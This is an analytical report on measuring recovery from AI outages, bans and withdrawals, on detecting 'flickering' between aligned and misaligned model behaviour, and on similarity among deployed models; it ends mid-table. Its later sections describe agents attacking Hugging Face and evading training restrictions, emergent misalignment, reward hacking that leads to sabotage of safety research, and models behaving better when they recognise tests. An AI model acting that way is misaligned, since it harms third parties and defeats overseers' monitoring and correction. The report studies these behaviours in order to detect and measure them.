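Suppose an office loses its AI model for several weeks. To measure its recovery time, it should first record what stopped, who was affected, when the disruption began and ended, and which substitutes people could still use. It then needs a baseline, the output it would have had without the disruption. Several earlier weeks, adjusted for holidays, give a better baseline than one, and comparison with a similar office that kept its AI helps to rule out other causes. Finally, the office has to decide in advance what counts as a return to normal, such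 as output within 5 per cent of the baseline for three days running. If output normally varies by more than that margin, the office may seem to recover by chance.

If people make up the shortfall at a rate proportional to its size, the shortfall after t days is

S(t) = S₀ · e^(−λt)

where S₀ is the initial shortfall and λ the recovery rate. The logarithms of the shortfalls then lie on a straight line with slope −λ, and the half-life is 0.693/λ.

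Suppose output is 40 per cent below normal on the day of the outage, 20 per cent below on day 2 and 10 per cent below on day 4. The half-life is two days, the recovery time (1/λ) is 2.9 days, and output comes within 5 per cent of normal on day 6. A year later, a similar outage again cuts output by 40 per cent, but the half-life is now five days, and output comes within 5 per cent of normal only on day 15. The rise in recovery time from 2.9 to 7.2 days would signal slowing.

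Measurement error makes the signal less certain than it looks. If each reading has an error of about three percentage points, the two recovery rates differ by 2.4 standard errors. If the half-life had risen only from two days to three, the difference would be about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

The exponential curve may also fit poorly, because a backlog shrinks linearly when staff clear it with a fixed amount of overtime. Larger backlogs take longer to clear, so recovery times are comparable only between events with a similar initial shortfall, duration and choice of substitutes.

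Output can return to normal because people adapt to working without the model or because the model comes back. Only recovery through adaptation shows whether people could do without the model. Most outages end within hours, long before anyone has adapted, so longer withdrawals are more informative.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned on 28 April. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) compared programmers in Italy with similar ones in France and Portugal. They used the public activity of 88,022 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output, counted as new projects, code updates and proposed changes, was 6.4 per cent lower during the ban than before it. In the four weeks after the ban, their output did not differ significantly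 from its level before the ban.

Their weekly estimates make it possible to try the procedure on real data. The table gives the percentage shortfall in output against two baselines, first the last week before the ban and then the average of the eight weeks before it. A minus sign means output was above the baseline.

| Baseline | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Week 7 | Week 8 |
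|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week before the ban | 7.9 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | −0.6 | −5.8 |
| Average of eight weeks | 9.5 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.1 | −4.0 |

ChatGPT was unavailable in weeks 1 to 4. The first three weeks look like a textbook recovery, with a half-life of four days on the first baseline but seven on the second. In week 4, however, the shortfall is almost as large as at the start.

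An exponential cannot describe that, and a half-life fitted to the first three weeks alone would not match the fourth. The most likely explanation is noise. The weekly estimates have standard errors of about four points, and Italian output was 6 per cent higher in two earlier weeks than in the last week before the ban. Holidays may also have contributed. Italy's 25 April holiday fell on a Tuesday in 2023, and Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days but not for people who also took the Monday off.

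Output may not have fallen even at first. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain and found no significant overall change in output in the first four working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Less experienced programmers were somewhat more likely to produce something, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that novices' output depended most on ChatGPT. The studies used different measures, as Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person did any work on a given day, and Bonabi and colleagues counted how much.

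An earlier version of the first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output, measured by software releases, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The average user in the sample made releases on only 2.4 per cent of days, and the broader measures of output showed no significant fall. The 2024 paper replaces this version.

Both versions found that Italians quickly started using tools to get round the ban. GitHub Copilot, an AI system for programmers, also remained available. Part of any recovery therefore came from regaining access to AI, and that part is little evidence of how well people worked without it. Bonabi and colleagues argue, based on their own checks, that such substitution hardly affected their results.

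Losing access to AI may also disrupt programming less than most other work. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) finds that the ban made financial analysts' forecasts less accurate and widened the gap between buying and selling prices for shares.

### Outages

Short outages are much more common than bans. The registry in *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists 5,868 failures at 30 AI and computing providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Of these, 709 (about seven a week) were disruptions at AI developers that affected programmers and lasted between one hour and a day.

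Wu used outages at OpenAI and Anthropic to study people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both when someone releases a new program and when existing programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs was 0.67 times its usual level. It was 0.82 times the usual level one day later, 0.66 times two days later and 1.23 times three days later. Programs already in use kept trading as usual.

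These numbers do not fit an exponential either. Wu attributes this to the outage delaying programs at different stages: those in final testing miss their release that day, those at an earlier stage miss theirs two days later, and the delayed work comes out on day 3. The total loss is therefore a better measure here than the half-life. Over the four days, it is about 0.6 days' worth of normal releases, almost twice the length of the outage, but the confidence interval runs from nearly zero to 1.2 days.

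The contrast between running programs and changing them is more informative than the recovery time. If a firm's programs run without AI, its customers can notice nothing during an AI outage even though the firm can no longer change those programs. Measuring only the interruption to customer service could therefore make the firm look fully resilient.

Stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages, and it fell more for companies with fresh news, according to the abstract of a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). The abstract does not give a recovery time.

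Using AI can also leave people better prepared for an outage. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it failed, apparently because they had learned from it. An outage that causes no shortfall can therefore mean that people kept their skills, gained new ones from AI, or never used it for anything important.

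### Switching to another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in time. Many programmers lost their preferred model overnight. Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026).

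Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days. Before the suspension, 82 per cent of their proposed code changes that named a Claude model named Fable 5. During it, under 1 per cent did, and three quarters named the older Claude Opus 4.8. The programmers proposed about as many changes per day during the suspension as before it. Relative to programmers who had used Opus 4.8 all along, they merged 1.4 percentage points more of their changes within a week when they had Fable 5, but the confidence interval, from −1.4 to 4.3, includes zero.

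By these measures, there was no shortfall to recover from. This is good evidence that these programmers could replace one model with another within a day, but no evidence that they could work without AI, because hardly any of them had to try. They had also had Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to come to depend on it in particular. The suspension therefore tested the supply of substitutes rather than resilience.

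The outcome was also insensitive to small changes in quality. Even before Fable 5 appeared, programmers merged more than nine in ten changes, and in a sample of 2,019 changes, authors merged 95 per cent themselves. These data would therefore not show whether a programmer accepted slightly worse work during the suspension.

Fable 5 accounted for only 27 per cent of the named changes after it returned. A simpler explanation than hysteresis is that Hua selected people who had tried the model in its first three days, when curiosity was highest. Anthropic had also released another model, Sonnet 5, the day before access to Fable 5 returned.

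In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can't switch to another chatbot by asking ten frequent users in South Korea to give up all AI chatbots for four working days. The participants, half of them graduate students or undergraduates in technical fields, wrote 200 diary entries about moments when they wanted to use one. They put tasks off until the study was over, avoided some entirely and accepted lower quality in their writing, and some participants worked overtime.

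A four-day study of ten volunteers is too small and too short to estimate recovery time, but the volunteers' diaries show three ways to overestimate resilience. The amount of output may hold steady because quality has dropped, people are working longer hours, or they have postponed the hard tasks. Any record of a withdrawal should therefore include output quality, hours worked and the backlog of postponed tasks.

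### A withdrawal by order

A planned withdrawal gives people more time to adapt. On 27 February 2026, President Trump announced that the federal government would stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to compromise on how the US military could use it (Ma, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, 2026). According to PBS, most agencies had to stop at once, but the Pentagon had six months to phase out technology already embedded in military platforms. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes the six months as applying to existing deployments generally.

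Some steps took only days or weeks. The General Services Administration, which buys for the government, removed Anthropic's products from its central purchasing list, and the State Department confirmed that it would drop them, according to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026). Replacing the model in daily work, from coding to automated office tasks, seems to have been harder. FedScoop, a government technology news site, later reported a planned award that would continue "vital" services for six months after the government's deal with Anthropic ended on 31 October. Those services would end about fourteen months after the order.

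The fourteen months reflect political decisions about a deadline and its extension, so they don't measure recovery time. Experts in government contracts questioned the justification for the award, and the agency may have preferred to keep the product. Measuring recovery time would require, for each agency, the date it stopped using Claude and the date its work returned to the former standard. It would also require knowing whether staff had switched to a rival model, because the dependence formula gives a different result for losing one supplier than for losing AI altogether.

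### Rollbacks

In a rollback, the developer replaces a deployed model with an earlier version. The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI reports that it changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began a rollback the next day that took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted four days in all.

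This rollback restored control quickly, but it was easy because the earlier version was still available and only days out of date, and nobody had yet rebuilt their work around the new one. Rolling back a model that customers had used for a year would be harder, so a record of rollbacks should include the age of the withdrawn version.

In the second case, by contrast, OpenAI reversed the withdrawal within days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they were attached to the older model's manner, and OpenAI made it available again to paying subscribers. GPT-5 was more capable by most tests, but OpenAI could not have kept GPT-4o withdrawn without losing goodwill.

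A measure of output would not have detected this, since people who missed GPT-4o could still do their work. But the episode does not mean that OpenAI had lost the ability to withdraw a model. Bringing GPT-4o back was easy, and no one had shown that keeping it would cause serious harm. The episode would be worrying if users' objections had reversed a withdrawal made for safety, but the April rollback, made for something like that reason, was not reversed.

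### Regaining control after an incident

Tracking a developer's recovery requires four dates: when the misbehaviour starts, when the developer notices it, when the developer has stopped it, and when the public learns of it. The table gives these dates for four incidents in 2026, based on company statements and press reports. "By" marks the latest possible date where the exact one is uncertain.

| Incident | Start | Developer aware | Contained | Public |
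|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breach three organisations during Anthropic's misconfigured tests | April | By 30 July | By 31 August | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11 July | 20 July | From 20 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |
| An agent evades restrictions during an OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

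The Hugging Face attack has the clearest dates. It lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI took nine days to notice, and by then the attack had been over for a week, so a short interval between detection and containment would mean little here.

The delays in the table get shorter over time. Anthropic's may have been more than three months, while OpenAI's was nine days in July and at most five in September. But recent delays always look short, even if developers are no faster at noticing incidents, because the recent incidents that will take long to find have not been discovered yet. If two incidents started every month, and developers noticed one after five days and the other after 120, then at the end of September they would know of both April incidents but only the first of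 September's. The average delay would appear to have fallen from 62.5 days to five, although nothing had improved.

Better monitoring can distort the figures in the opposite direction. If a developer searches its old records and finds subtle incidents it would once have missed, its average delay goes up even though its detection has improved. Delays are therefore comparable only between incidents that were about equally hard to notice. Planted incidents, like those Chan and colleagues propose, would solve this problem because testers can repeat them at the same difficulty.

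The incidents also differ greatly in size. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, while the September incident involved a single agent. Stopping hundreds of cooperating agents in a few days would be a very different achievement from stopping one training run in the same time.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After the 20 September incident, OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

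These pauses are evidence that developers can still stop, at considerable commercial cost. Their length is a poor measure of recovery because it may reflect how careful the company is. A more informative measure would be whether the same kind of failure returns after work resumes. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the September incident followed 23 days later. If the two failures had a common cause, the August pause did not remove it.

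### Is recovery getting slower?

There has been no series of similar events that could show whether users have become more resilient to losing AI. Italy's ban removed one chatbot from the whole country in 2023, when AI did far less of a programmer's work. The suspension of Fable 5 removed one of several good models from the same supplier. The ban may have reduced output by 6 per cent and the suspension may have had no measurable effect, but that difference does not mean that programmers became more resilient in between.

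Wu's outages come closest to a fair comparison. The immediate fall in new trading programs did not differ significantly between 2025 and 2026. But even the estimate for both years together is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.92. If each year supplied about half of the evidence, activity on the day of an outage would have had to drop by nearly half from 2025 to 2026 for the difference to be clear. The comparison also covers only the initial fall in activity, so it would not detect a decline in resilience that appeared only as slower recovery.

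For developers, four incidents of such different kinds within six months are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

An organisation could build a better record by withdrawing its AI from one team for a week, several times a year, and allowing no substitute. A single day would be too short to reveal a half-life of two days or more. With the three-point errors assumed in the worked example, three such weeks in each year would be just enough to distinguish a half-life of two days from one of three days.

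## Switching between aligned and misaligned behaviour

Measuring recovery time makes sense only if the system returns to its earlier state. A strong disturbance can instead push it out of its basin into another stable state, where it stays until a later disturbance pushes it back. A system that jumps repeatedly between stable states before settling in one is said to be *flickering*. An AI system that alternates between periods of aligned and misaligned behaviour might be flickering, which would mean that its aligned behaviour is only one of two stable states.

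### Two states of a lake

*Flickering as an early warning signal* simulates a lake in which P is the amount of phosphorus in the water. Without random disturbances,

dP/dt = α − sP + r · P⁸/(P⁸ + 1)

The control parameter is α, the inflow from the land. The second term is the loss to the sediment and the outflow. The third is the release of phosphorus back from the sediment, which rises steeply as P approaches 1. With s and r both at 1, the lake has two stable states when α is between 0.39 and 0.66. Halfway between those limits, the clear state is at P = 0.53, the turbid state at 1.49, and the boundary between their basins at 0.98.

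The simulation adds random disturbances proportional to P, with strength σ. If σ is 0.05, P fluctuates around the clear state with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the edge is more than 20 standard deviations away and the lake stays clear until α is close to 0.66. If σ is 0.25, the edge is only four or five standard deviations away, and the lake sometimes crosses it. When α rose steadily from 0.25 to 0.75, the strongly disturbed lake began to flicker at an α of about 0.45, long before the fold. Its variance rose beforehand, but its autocorrelation hardly changed until the jumps had begun.

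Flickering reveals where the second state is, which slowing does not. If disturbances are equally strong everywhere, the share of time p(x) that a system spends near each value x gives the shape V of the ground under the ball:

V(x) = −(σ²/2) · ln p(x) + constant

Each peak in the data corresponds to a valley, so two peaks suggest two stable states. In the simulations, this method found both states of the lake, but under strong disturbances it also indicated valleys that did not exist.

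Flickering is weaker evidence that a tipping point is near, because the simulated lake also flickered when α stayed constant and only the disturbances grew stronger.

*Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* (2012) applies the idea to Lake Erhai in China. In a record of the lake's past, variance rose, autocorrelation fell, and the values formed two weak peaks before nutrients turned the water turbid. Critical slowing down should have raised autocorrelation, but flickering can lower it if the lake switches back and forth between states in the long gaps between measurements, because each measurement is then a poor predictor of the next. Two weak peaks in a sparse record are modest evidence, and the argument for flickering depends on all three changes together.

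### What could flicker in AI

Mixed behaviour from a deployed language model may be only the result of random sampling. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are usually fixed, but it chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question well nine times and badly the tenth. If it keeps no memory between runs, the bad answer has no effect on the next one. Even if the results fall into two groups, that doesn't show that the model has basins of attraction, because coin tosses also fall into two groups without them.

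Flickering requires something that changes and carries over from one moment to the next. Three kinds of AI system have it.

| System | What carries over | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training | The weights, saved at intervals as *checkpoints* | Further training on good examples |
| A long-running agent | Its memory and the conversation so far | Corrections from users, or its own notes |
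| A population of agents | Messages, and the share of agents that misbehave | Agents that refuse to join in, or that report the others |

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face shows that many agents can misbehave together. But it was a single surge, and flickering would mean several, with long returns to normal behaviour between them. Copies of one model may also act alike because they have the same weights, without influencing each other.

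### The spell-length test

Suppose a tester checks an agent every hour and finds misaligned behaviour in 10 per cent of checks. If the checks are independent, a misaligned spell ends at the next check nine times out of ten, so it lasts an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, checks. Only one spell in 100,000 would last six checks or more.

Now suppose that misaligned spells last six checks on average, with the agent still misaligned at 10 per cent of checks overall. Aligned spells must then last nine times as long, or 54 checks. At each check the agent leaves the misaligned state with probability 1/6 and the aligned state with probability 1/54, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is 1 − 1/6 − 1/54, or 0.81.

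| | Independent checks | Persistent states |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks misaligned | 10% | 10% |
| Average misaligned spell | 1.1 checks | 6 checks |
| Average aligned spell | 10 checks | 54 checks |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0 | 0.81 |
| Misaligned spells in 1,000 checks | 90 | 17 |

With independent checks, the number of spells in 1,000 checks has a standard deviation of about eight, so 17 spells is clearly distinguishable from 90. A series of 100 checks is far less useful, because about one in seven such series from the persistent agent would contain no misaligned checks.

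The checks also have to be close enough together. If the tester checked the persistent agent once a day instead of once an hour, the autocorrelation would be below 0.01, and the agent's spells would look like independent lapses.

Long spells of aligned or misaligned behaviour do not prove that an agent has two stable states. An agent with one stable state might drift slowly around it and sometimes fall below the tester's pass mark for hours. A pass-or-fail result can't distinguish the two cases because it has only two values in both, so the tester also needs a graded score. Two stable states should produce many high scores, many low scores and few in between, while slow drift around one state should produce scores that cluster around a single peak.

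If an agent's memory can be saved, a quicker test is to save it at a random moment, load it into 20 copies and give each copy the same check, then repeat this at other moments. If misbehaviour comes only from random sampling, at a rate of 10 per cent, about two copies will misbehave each time, and ten or more will do so about once in 140,000 attempts. If it depends on a persistent state held in memory, nearly all the copies will misbehave at some moments and hardly any at others. Because the checks run on copies, they don't change the original agent.

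### Prompts, updates and awareness of tests

A tester can accidentally produce long misaligned spells by repeating each question many times before moving to the next. For example, a test might ask ten questions, each 50 times in a row. If nine of them produce misaligned answers 2 per cent of the time and the other does so 82 per cent of the time, the overall rate is 10 per cent. The average misaligned spell then lasts about three answers, even though the model has no memory and each answer is independent of the last. Asking the questions in random order reduces the average to 1.1.

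Updates cause a similar problem. If a developer changes a model's instructions for two weeks and then restores the old ones, the model's behaviour may change and change back, which would look in the record like one long spell in another state. Testers should log every version of the model, its instructions and its tools, and compare spells only within one version.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to exclude, since some models behave better when they notice a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the situations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 10 per cent. If its successor recognises 90 per cent, the measured rate falls to 5 per cent, although the successor behaves no better in real use.

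An agent's awareness of being tested can also create spells of aligned or misaligned behaviour. If the tester runs all the realistic scenarios in one week out of five, the checks will find misaligned behaviour only in that week. An agent with memory might also conclude midway through a job that it is being tested and behave well from then on. Its belief about its situation would have changed lastingly, but its tendency to misbehave when unobserved would be the same.

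Testers can group the checks by whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test, and measure spells separately in each group. This only partly helps, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Disguised checks based on real tasks are also useful if they are spread evenly over the whole period.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known sudden change in AI behaviour is *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after further training (*fine-tuning*) on examples of insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of harmful answers was 20 per cent on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

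In their own replication with the eight questions, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for a model fine-tuned on secure code. The effect depended heavily on the question. On a scale of 0 to 100, the insecure-code model's average alignment score was 32 points below the other model's when asked for its wish, but only 2 points lower on a question about being fed up with one's husband. A tester who asked these questions in blocks would find long runs of misaligned answers. But both models had fixed weights, so the 7.5 per cent is the share of misaligned answers sampled from an unchanging model.

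The state changes during training. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, usually twice with different random seeds, and compared the results at successive checkpoints. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and three more in one run. Misalignment rose by 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point scale in the two runs of Llama-3.1-70B, and the smaller effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). These look like a weaker and a stronger version of the same change, so the mixed results may not mean that there are two basins, with chance deciding which one a run enters.

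In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, misalignment stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then rose sharply. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last checkpoint without a significant effect came between steps 8 and 36. By then the models had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-code task on average. But all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after only 39 per cent of the training progress.

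About eight checkpoints per run are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The measured onset also depends on the amount of test data, because a gradual effect becomes statistically significant earlier in a larger sample. The search for the last safe checkpoint started at the end of training and worked backwards until it reached a safe one. If a model had become misaligned early, recovered, and then become misaligned for good, this search would have found only the last change. The complete series of scores would show flickering better.

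Choosing what to measure matters as much as the number of checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Arnold and Lörch (2025) attribute only about 3 per cent of the total change in behaviour during such fine-tuning to alignment, and find that alignment degrades last, after changes in style and persona have peaked. A sudden shift in a model's overall output may therefore have little to do with misalignment.

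### Training a model back and forth

If fine-tuning moves a model between two stable states, reversing the training should reveal hysteresis. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also tried the opposite order. At every 25th checkpoint, the model gave 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and another model scored them.

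The strong hysteresis apparent in the initial results was largely an artefact of answer length. Risky advice made the model misaligned, about 40 safe examples realigned it, and it then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

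Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the direction in which fine-tuning changes the weights turns sharply as misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues looked for this transition by comparing the weight changes over the five steps before each point in training with those over the five steps after it. They found one sharp turn near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. The later phases had many turns without a clear relation to behaviour. They tested a single model with one main data set, so their results do not rule out a transition elsewhere, but they do show that the turn is not reliable as a general warning sign.

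The scoring can make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and was still coherent. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and their average fell steadily from 75 to 60, 45 and 30, the share of answers below 30 would rise from 0.1 per cent to 2, 16 and 50 per cent. A graph of that share would appear to show a sudden drop in alignment, even though the model had changed at a constant pace.

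### Misalignment after reward hacking

Betley and colleagues deliberately trained models on harmful data, but a model can also become misaligned by learning to cheat. In *reward hacking*, a model earns a high score in training without doing the task, for example by passing a program's tests without solving the problem. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, including by sabotaging safety research.

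Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it for 24 steps on 103 programming problems with faulty tests and repeated the training five times. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. By the end, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Their misalignment scores, averaged over several kinds of tests, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs.

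Cheating alone did not determine the outcome. When the training instructions described it as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but ended with about the same misalignment as models that had not. (Golechha and colleagues, using other models, found no benefit from such instructions.)

The model switched from not cheating to cheating, with no sign that it switched back for long. Averaging several runs can also hide how abrupt the change was. If five runs each jumped from zero to full cheating, one each at steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, their average would rise steadily by 20 percentage points every four steps. To see the jump, researchers have to plot each run separately or align the runs by the step at which cheating began.

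Even an abrupt rise in every run would not establish a tipping point. Cheating earns more reward throughout training, so training pushes the state directly, whereas a control parameter would change how stable each state is. The number of training steps is therefore a poor control parameter. A better one would be the share of problems on which cheating is rewarded, held constant while the model's behaviour settles.

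Jose and Stastny also give a reason not to use a model's stated opinions as the state variable. Before the cheating began, they trained some models on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. These models expressed that view consistently, even in debate. After learning to cheat, however, they became more misaligned than the other models, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55. Anyone monitoring their stated opinions would have predicted less misalignment.

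### Training on a model's own answers

Developers often train models on answers that the models themselves have produced, and this could create two stable states. Suppose that a model gives a misaligned answer to some question with probability p. In each round, the developer takes three answers and trains the model to give whichever kind is in the majority. The new probability is

p′ = 3p² − 2p³

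This leaves p unchanged at 0, ½ and 1. If 40 per cent of answers are misaligned at the start, the share falls to 10 per cent after four rounds, but if 60 per cent are, it rises to 90 per cent. The aligned and misaligned states are both stable, and the boundary between their basins is at one half. Near that boundary, random differences between samples could determine which state a model reaches.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained 108 models to misbehave, then tried seven methods of making them more consistent with themselves. The methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but tended to increase sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Sycophancy decreased in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method.

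Africa and Mani describe aligned and misaligned "modes" within one model, and suggest that training reinforces misbehaviour that stays the same under small changes to the question. That resembles a difference in resilience. But training on the model's own answers without selecting among them explained much of the decrease in other kinds of misbehaviour, so the majority rule was not the only cause. The experiment also compared models only before and after one round, so it is unknown whether repeated rounds lead to two separate outcomes, or whether models ever cross between them.

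### Tipping within a conversation

A conversation has a changing state even if the weights are fixed, because each answer becomes part of the text that the model reads next. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) and *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) represent desirable content B, undesirable content D and the conversation so far as vectors. The content whose vector has the larger dot product with the conversation's vector comes next. If B·D is larger than B·B, each desirable answer increases the undesirable content's dot product more than the desirable content's, until the output becomes undesirable. If B·D is smaller, the desirable state is stable.

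In one simulation of this process, all 50 runs tipped, 40 of them at the fifth step, with a mean of 5.1 steps and a spread of 0.4. This regularity is evidence against flickering, because when random disturbances push a system out of a stable state, the waiting times vary widely, with a standard deviation about as large as the mean. In this simulation, the conversation drifts steadily towards the tipping point and crosses it once.

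The model is still useful for monitoring because it defines a state variable that testers can calculate after every turn. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* reports that the model correctly predicted the direction and rough timing of tipping in tests on three AI model families. A study of flickering would have to follow much longer conversations and record whether the AI returns to desirable output by itself, how long it stays there, and whether it tips again.

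### Other transitions in training

Several studies from 2026 use the physics of phase transitions, such as freezing, to describe how models change. They look for an *order parameter*, a quantity that distinguishes one phase from another. None measures how well aligned behaviour recovers after a disturbance.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) comes closest to the theory of flickering. It describes the sudden appearance of a capability as the crossing of a barrier, at a rate that follows the same exponential law as many chemical reactions. After calibration with one early measurement per model family, the law's predictions for held-out models had a median error of 5 per cent. Flickering also involves crossing barriers, but in both directions. If misalignment appeared in this way, a chance crossing could produce it without any loss of resilience in the aligned state, so there might be no slowing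 to detect beforehand.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, compare post-training to crystallisation. A pretrained model can produce many different patterns of "random" numbers, but fine-tuning makes it settle on one, which largely persists through later training. The variety of a model's answers would be an easy order parameter to measure. However, a loss of variety is not misalignment, since a model could settle just as firmly on good behaviour.

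*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) finds that the relation between reasoning and truthfulness changes with model size. In eight models of the Pythia family, higher reasoning scores went with lower truthfulness scores (a correlation of −0.989), while in larger models from several families the two rose together. Because the comparison across sizes uses separate models, it can't show whether a model recovers from misaligned behaviour or how long it stays in either state. The size at which the relation changed also differed about 60-fold between families, so it is a poor general threshold.

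### Data that would show flickering

None of these results meets the definition of flickering, and neither do the misbehaviour rates that developers publish in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The test results that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were a good reason for caution, but a model can be unreliable either because it fails at random or because it enters a persistent bad state. Only the order of its passes and failures could distinguish the two.

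Researchers could look for flickering in training by fixing the share of bad examples in the data, for instance at 15 per cent. They would start some copies of a model from an aligned state and others from a misaligned one, and train both groups until their scores stopped drifting. If the two groups' scores still differed however long training lasted, the model would have two stable states at that share. The good and bad examples should have the same length and style, to avoid the artefact that Rao and colleagues found.

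The researchers would then continue training at the same share and test every checkpoint with the same questions in random order. The random selection of examples would supply the disturbances. If misaligned spells lasted six checkpoints and aligned spells lasted 54, 20 complete cycles would take 1,200 checkpoints. Collecting 720 answers per checkpoint, as Schreiber and Goldstein did for each model, would produce 864,000 answers, fewer than the roughly one million in their whole study.

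Repeating the experiment with a slightly larger share of bad examples would show whether that share acts as a control parameter. If it weakens the aligned state, aligned spells should get shorter and misaligned ones longer, say 30 and 12 checkpoints instead of 54 and 6. If it only strengthens the disturbances, both kinds of spell should get shorter, perhaps 27 and 3 checkpoints. The model would then switch twice as often but still spend 10 per cent of its time misaligned.

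## Similarity among deployed AI models

When one AI model fails, people can often turn to another, as programmers did when they lost Claude Fable 5. Switching helps only if the second model does not have the same fault. If most of the models in use share the same faults, a failure that would have stayed local can affect them all at once. Similarity among models may therefore determine how abrupt a loss of control would be.

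### Why similar parts change together

*Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) reviews networks whose parts can each flip between two states, such as banks (solvent or not) and local populations (alive or extinct), and tend to stay in the same state as their neighbours. If the parts differ and have few connections, each flips at a different level of the driver, so the network changes gradually. When the parts are alike and have many connections, those connections help them recover from small shocks until, at some level of the driver, they all flip together.

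Suppose ten hospitals each keep the ability to work without AI until the pressure D to give it up exceeds a threshold θ. Hospitals that still have the ability lend staff to the others, and each such neighbour raises a hospital's threshold by c. A hospital then loses the ability when

D > θ + c · (number of other hospitals that still have it)

| Thresholds of the ten hospitals | Support c | First loss at D = | Last loss at D = |
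|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 52, 54, … 68 | 0 | 50 | 68 |
| 50, 52, 54, … 68 | 1 | 59 | 68 |
| 50, 52, 54, … 68 | 3 | 77 | 77 |
| All 59 | 0 | 59 | 59 |

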